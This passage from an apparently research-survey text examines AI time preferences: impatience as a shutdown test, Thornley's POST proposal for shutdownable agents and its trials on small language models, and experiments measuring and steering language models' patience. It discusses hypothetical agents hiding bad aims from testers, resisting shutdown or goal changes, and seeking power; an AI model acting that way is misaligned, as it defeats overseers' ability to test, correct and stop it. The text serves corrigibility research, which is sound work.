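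Now suppose the program discounts by 35 per cent an hour. A reward a week away has a weight of 0.65^168, or about 4 × 10^−32, so the planet's worth of paperclips counts for about 0.0002 of a paperclip today, and the program steals the wire and gives itself away. If it could take over in less than about six days, it would still prefer to wait, so the testers would need to guess how fast it could take over, or choose a steeper rate.

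The shape of the curve matters here because the test works only if the program gives distant rewards very little weight, and even extreme present bias does not ensure that. A hyperbolic program with k = 1,000 per hour values a reward one hour away at about a thousandth of an immediate one, which makes it far more impatient than the exponential program at short delays. But it still values a reward a week away at about 1/168,000 of an immediate one. The planet is then worth more than 10^22 paperclips to it today, so it hides its aims.

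An impatient agent is dangerous in other ways. It will accept a plan that gains it a few paperclips today and destroys the world tomorrow, because it gives tomorrow almost no weight. It may also write or train other programs, and an agent that cares only about the next five minutes has no reason to make its successors equally impatient, as long as they do what it wants during those five minutes. Likewise, an agent that gives the future too little weight to resist correction will do little to protect its own impatience from change.

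A program that passed the test could still have bad aims that the test missed. Its designers would have to make it more patient afterwards to get useful work from it, and it would then have a reason to hide any such aims.

### Patience within a lifespan

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), keeps agents patient but gives up the completeness of their preferences. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, measured in steps before shutdown. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

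Such an agent still prefers finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first, if it runs for two steps either way. But it has no preference between finding 101 facts in a two-step life and finding 50 in a one-step life. Raising the 101 to 1,000 would still not create a preference, so the agent isn't exactly indifferent between the two. The proof of the third theorem fails for this agent because its preferences don't rank "running" against "stopped".

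When this agent has to choose between lives of different lengths, it picks one at random. Thornley argues that this would not make it resist shutdown about half the time, because a capable agent is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it sees some chance of running for each possible length, so its actions change only the probabilities of those lengths.

Thornley adds an assumption to predict what the agent will do then. Someone who has no preference among five ice cream flavours will not bribe the seller to make one flavour more likely. Likewise, an agent with no preference between lifespans should not give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley calls this property *neutrality* and proves that it follows from the two assumptions together.

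In one example, an agent wants to make paperclips and its operators want to shut it down. If the agent resists, it will lose one paperclip at the first step.

| | Chance of a one-step life | Paperclips in a one-step life | Chance of a two-step life | Paperclips in a two-step life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

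An agent that maximises its expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one lifespan at a time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in each lifespan, so it allows shutdown, however many paperclips a longer life would bring. It does so only if resisting makes it worse off in at least one lifespan and better off in none.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice* (Cullen et al., 2026) tested the proposal on game-playing programs and on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In training, a model faced the same choice 32 times and received less reward each time it chose a lifespan it had already chosen. It could therefore earn the most reward by varying the lifespan at random and choosing well within each one. After training, both language models did this almost perfectly on new tasks of the same kind.

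The researchers then gave the models 500 questions of a different kind, in which a model could lower its score within each lifespan to make a longer life more likely.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions on which this was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

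This supports Thornley's prediction that training on lifespans will carry over to neutrality, since the training included no such questions. But a neutral agent would never choose to influence shutdown in these cases, and the trained models still gave that answer a probability of 0.23 to 0.30. The tests also used multiple-choice questions rather than tasks that require pursuing a goal over time. In further tests, Qwen behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Llama avoided influencing shutdown more broadly, even when influencing it would have raised its score within each lifespan.

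Thorstad's main criticism is that neutral agents give up too much. In one example, a program lives for two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary program presses the button and collects more coins, while a neutral one presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer life would bring. Cullen and colleagues count both as fully useful because they measure how well a program does within the lifespan it has chosen. They accept that this is not the everyday meaning of "useful" and leave testing for everyday usefulness to later work.

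Thorstad also compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether they go to jail or stay free, they will be better off with the money. That reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley replies to a similar example that the reasoning fails only for people who would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one. This shows that the agent is not confused, but it doesn't answer the complaint about performance, because its users may well want it to run longer.

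How much they would lose depends on what counts as the end of a life. *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, an earlier account of the proposal, measures the length of a life by when somebody presses the shutdown button. Falling down the stairs and breaking would then make a robot's life worse but not shorter, so a neutral robot would still take care on the stairs. The loss would be mostly confined to cases where the agent could do more good by delaying the button press, which are the cases where designers most want it not to try to delay it.

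Neutrality does not rule out everything an agent might do to keep its influence. In a reply to readers about the new tests, the proposal's defenders accept that a neutral agent would build other agents if this helped it enough within each lifespan. They expect exact copies to be neutral too, since changing the copies without damaging their abilities would probably require retraining. They also expect that a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to hide its actions in order to live longer, so it would be easier to catch.

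Neutrality also doesn't remove the conflict between an agent and its later selves, because Thornley's proposal allows any discount curve within a lifespan. A neutral agent with sliding weights would still have a reason to fix them in place and to resist engineers who wanted to change its goals while it kept running. The engineers could avoid this resistance by shutting the agent down before changing it, provided that it did not regard the restarted program as a continuation of the same life.

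## What time preferences artificial agents have

Arguments about shutdown and self-binding usually take an agent's discount weights as given, but researchers have to find out what a real program's weights are. The discount factor used in training is one clue, though the trained program's choices may not match it.

### The factor used in training

In reinforcement learning, designers pick γ before training starts, often for practical reasons. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) explain in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that discounting generally stabilizes learning, because a program's estimates of distant rewards are noisy, and that a γ close to 1 can make training slow and unstable. So designers who care only about a program's final score in a video game may still train it with γ = 0.99. If the program makes 15 decisions a second, it learns to give half weight to points 4.6 seconds away.

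The discount factor used in training is even less informative about a language model's time preferences. The model first learns to predict text and then to give answers that score well. Any discount factor in the second stage applies to the steps of producing an answer, not to the months mentioned in a question about money. A model trained with γ = 1 could still prefer 50 dollars today to 100 next year, perhaps because it learned from text written by people with that preference.

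### Programs that discount hyperbolically

Exponential discounting suits learning programs because they can update every stored value by the same rule at every step. A program can still discount hyperbolically if it runs many exponential learners side by side and averages them, as the learner that passed Mazur's slope test did. In 2019 William Fedus and colleagues brought this method to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Learners with evenly spread discount factors give a hyperbola with k = 1. For any other k, the learner with factor γ needs the weight

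w(γ) = (1/k) × γ^(1/k − 1),

because the average of γ^t under these weights is (1/k)/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1+kt).

A program can run only a finite number of learners, so it follows the hyperbola only up to a point. Ten learners with discount factors of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 give a reward 10 steps away a weight of 0.087, close to the hyperbola's 0.091. At 100 steps they give it 0.0006 instead of 0.0099, because only the most patient learner still gives it more than a negligible weight. Beyond that, the program discounts almost exponentially, at that learner's rate. Its weights therefore have a finite sum, unlike those of a true hyperbola.

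Moghimi and colleagues object that the 2019 program starts its discounting afresh at every step (its weights slide), so it doesn't pursue any single goal over time. Whether such a program can protect itself from its later choices depends on how its learners value those choices. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's program removed the 16 from Tuesday's options because its learners valued Tuesday by what the whole program would do. If each learner instead values Tuesday by what it would do if it alone chose, the patient learners base their values on waiting for the 30. On Monday, keeping the choice is then worth 10.8 on average, while removing the 16 is worth only 10. The program, now a naive agent, therefore keeps the choice and takes the 16 on Tuesday.

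Moghimi and colleagues fix the weights relative to the start of each game or task. As time passes, their program gives more weight to the more patient learners by multiplying each learner's weight by γ^t and rescaling. With the ten learners above, the most patient one's weight rises from 10 per cent at the start to 69 per cent after ten steps. Sozou's agent does the same calculation when it lowers its estimate of the hazard rate because a reward has survived. The program becomes more patient over time and ends up with the time preferences of an agent that rewrote itself at the start.

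On 50 Atari video games, a program with fixed discount weights beat one with sliding weights in 39, with a median improvement of 18 per cent, though both used the same hyperbola. The fixed version kept a considerable lead even when the sliding version also received the time as an input. This suggests that fixing the weights improves performance in practice, but consistency may not be the whole reason. The program with fixed weights grows more patient during a game, which may also help because the score counts late points as much as early ones. Separating the two effects would require comparing programs that were equally patient on average.

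Moghimi and colleagues also show that the effect of the curve's shape depends on the agent's attitude to risk. In a small grid, an agent chooses among six goals. The two nearest are gambles that may pay nothing, and the furthest pays either 30 or 40. An agent that ignores risk chooses the first goal with hyperbolic discounting (k = 1) and the second with exponential discounting (γ = 0.8). A moderately cautious agent instead goes further with hyperbolic discounting, choosing the fifth goal rather than the third. This is because the hyperbolic curve flattens out, which favours a distant, safe reward over one at a middling distance.

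Other researchers want programs to predict their later choices and plan around them. Cao and Wang study such sophisticated agents in discrete time, and *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) studies them in continuous time. When designers depart from exponential discounting, their choice of training method therefore also determines whether the agent will be naive, sophisticated or committed to its first plan. Miller and Yampolskiy expected an AGI with unplanned preferences to start out time-inconsistent. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a program one constant discount factor γ, so the inconsistency would have to come from another source, such as human text.

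### Asking language models about money

Researchers usually measure a language model's patience as psychologists measure a person's, by having it choose between sums of money paid at different times. Results conflict on whether models are more patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less patient, and in *LLM economicus?* (2024) every model tested discounted more steeply than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite using a standard 27-choice questionnaire.

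| Who answered | k per day | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Human comparison group | 0.013 | 77 days |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the models' rates as 3 to 8 times lower than the human rate. The figure of 3 comes from a run in which Qwen3-4B was told to answer as a heroin patient. Without that instruction, the models' rates were 5 to 8 times lower.

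In a second test, the researchers raised or lowered the delayed amount in each of the 27 questions until the model switched its choice. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of them, with a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076, both higher than the human figure. It therefore looks less patient than people on this test, although it looked five times more patient than them on the first. When it reasoned in writing before answering, it switched on only 10 questions. In one case it took 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week, citing the usefulness of having the money at once. The larger Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin patient, once chose to wait 117 days for the same amount it could have had immediately.

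A single k describes a model poorly when its answers look like these. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of models. An agent with orderly preferences becomes more willing to wait as the extra payment grows and less willing as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

The questionnaire also can't show the shape of a model's discount curve, because its scoring assumes a hyperbola. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested the shape by having models choose between 1,000 dollars now and amounts from 500 to 30,000 dollars after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size. The main analysis excluded models with inconsistent answers, so the result applies only to the more consistent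 ones.

*Utility Engineering* infers that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The hyperbolic shape of their discounting doesn't establish this alone, since a hyperbola with a large discount parameter k gives little weight to anything a few months away. The models may also have learned hyperbolic discounting from descriptions of human choices. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model asked to explain why it had switched to a later payment answered that people often exhibit hyperbolic discounting.

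### Deadlines, job offers and marshmallows

Even if a model gives inconsistent answers about how much extra money would justify a wait, it might still handle time sensibly in a practical decision. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, often with a deadline for receiving the money. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time.

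Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the smaller sum in nearly every such case. Qwen3-4B did so only 24 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did so 50 per cent of the time, because it almost always picked the option listed first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models applied a ten-year cutoff without reasoning about delivery. But the larger sum arrived after exactly ten years, so a model that checked the delivery date would have given the same answers for these deadlines. Varying the delivery date would distinguish between the two explanations.

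Without a deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the larger sum 94 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose it when it was listed second, but only 23 per cent of the time when it was listed first. We can learn little about patience even from the consistent answers, because the larger sum was 5 to 25 times the smaller one, a return of about 18 to 40 per cent a year. A good financial adviser would recommend it to most people, however much they prefer early rewards.

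Job offers provide a less direct measure. In a standard economic model of job search, a worker either accepts a wage for good or turns it down and waits for another offer. If wages are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and an unemployed worker receives nothing, a worker with a discount factor of δ = 0.5 should accept any wage above 27, and one with δ = 0.9 should hold out for at least 63. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred language models' discount factors from their decisions in such a search. The models' choices in the search were harder to reconcile with any stable preference than their choices in simple games about sharing money.

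In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a version of the marshmallow test, a well-known experiment on children's self-control. The model could eat an imaginary marshmallow at any minute for 1 point, which ended the run, or wait about 20 minutes for 2 points. It received a message after each minute. Over 19,200 runs, the model ate the marshmallow at once in 12.5 per cent, ate it later before the wait was over in 11.6 per cent, and waited to the end in the rest.

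Neither discount curve explains the later lapses. An agent that waits at the start must value 2 points at the end more than 1 point now. Each minute brings the 2 points closer, while eating now is still worth 1, so waiting becomes steadily more attractive under any curve that falls with delay. The assigned character mattered far more. In any given minute, the odds of giving in were 66 times higher when the model played a child than when it played an adult. When the researchers assigned no age and no craving for sweets, the model nearly always waited. The test therefore mostly measured how the model plays a role.

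### Changing patience from inside

If a model's patience depends so much on its instructions, researchers may want a more direct way to control it. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, recorded the activations while Qwen3-32B processed short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answers gave them a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activations while it answered new questions.

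In one test, the model chose between money now and a larger sum after a delay of one hour to ten years. The table gives the results for the strongest steering at one layer.

| Steering | Average multiple required to wait | Share of choices for the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.3 | 36% |
| None | 2.7 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 1.1 | 80% |

The gap between short-term and long-term steering was largest at a delay of ten years. With short-term steering, the model chose the immediate amount even when the delayed amount was 100 times as large, the most that Mráz and Shenk offered. With long-term steering, it chose to wait once the delayed amount was about 1.8 times as large. These thresholds differ by a factor of at least 56 and correspond to annual returns of at least 58 per cent and about 6 per cent. Steering with random directions of the same size had much smaller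 effects and did not consistently make the model more patient or more impatient.

The strongest steering was drastic, adding a direction between a third and two thirds the size of the model's normal activations. Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention, so the direction may have changed the model's style of thinking as well as its patience. On a travel-planning test, moderate steering towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that the model's itineraries passed, but the strongest steering lowered it. Mráz and Shenk did not try telling the model to think further ahead, which might have worked just as well.

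Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and multiplied its odds of preferring long-term answers by about 3.4. They found that the model internally represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, but that its choices under a deadline depended on which option came first. A model can therefore represent time in detail without using that detail to make decisions.

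### Whether models would change their minds

In the marshmallow test, the model sometimes waited and then gave in, though not in a way that a discount curve would explain. The questions about money pose each choice at a single moment, so they can't show a model abandoning a plan as its date approaches. The test of hyperbolic discounting in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) has the same limit. It counts a model as hyperbolic if it takes a small reward now over a larger one later, but prefers the larger one when both are far in the future. In Halevy's terms, this is a test of stationarity, and failing it doesn't show that a person would change plans unless their tastes depend on delay rather than on the date.

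That assumption can hold automatically for a language model. Unless its developers change it, the same prompt produces the same range of answers on any day. So if the prompt mentions only amounts and delays, a model with a hyperbolic curve must reverse some of its choices as the dates approach. GPT-4o would do so if its choices between two future dates follow the curve it showed for choices between now and later. An agent that keeps notes may behave differently, because its next prompt contains its earlier plan and it might stick to that plan to be consistent. An experimenter could test this by having the same agent choose on Monday and again on Tuesday, with and without its notes.

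None of these experiments tested for self-binding, because none let a model give up some reward on Monday to remove an option from Tuesday's choice. Mráz and Shenk also did not test whether their steering changed how the model gathered resources or responded to shutdown, though the theorems on patience and shutdown suggest it could.

*Utility Engineering* comes closest to connecting these subjects, since it measured time preference, attitudes to power and corrigibility in the same project. To measure corrigibility, the researchers had models compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which the models' preferences had flipped. Larger models were more averse to large changes in their values and to gaining power by force, but their liking for other kinds of power did not change with size. The researchers did not compare these scores with the models' discount curves. Since the hyperbolic fit also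 improves with size, a correlation across models would not show that time preference caused the other attitudes.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to work out which rewards would explain an agent's observed behavior, without questioning the agent. Its users usually assume that the agent discounts exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines what happens when the agent does not.

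In one example, a person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t). The person can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), exercise one step later (−16), and benefit one step after that (30). Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person doesn't foresee this change, and so buys the membership but goes home without exercising. A sophisticated person foresees it and never buys the membership. A person who sticks to the first plan buys the membership and exercises.

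Now suppose an observer watches the naive person and knows how they discount. Two quite different sets of rewards explain the behaviour equally well.

| | Values the benefits of exercise | Just likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, when deciding whether to buy | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once at the gym | −16 + 15 = −1 | −1 |
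| Best plan with δ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Going home is worth 0 in both cases. Even if the person sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer when more is at stake, the two accounts predict every action with the same probability, so watching for longer would not help tell them apart. But an adviser who wants to know what the person would do with steadier preferences gets opposite answers from them.

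Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment that ends within a limited number of steps. Suppose the observer wants to predict behaviour under a new discount function that gives the next step a different weight from the agent's own. Then for any set of rewards there is another that produces the same behaviour now but different behaviour under the new function. This can happen with an exponential agent too, if the observer wants to predict its behaviour under a different δ. But if the agent discounts hyperbolically, no exponential curve avoids the problem in every environment, even one that matches the agent's weight on the next step.

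The theorem concerns behaviour in one fixed environment, so an observer may learn more by changing that environment. Offering the person the benefit of exercise without the exercise would distinguish the two accounts.

The same ambiguity makes an agent's interest in power hard to judge. Suppose a program declines to give up something now in exchange for more computing hardware later. It may have no use for the hardware, or it may value the hardware but discount the future steeply. If engineers made the program more patient, by retraining it or steering its activations, it would still turn the hardware down in the first case but could start to acquire it in the second.
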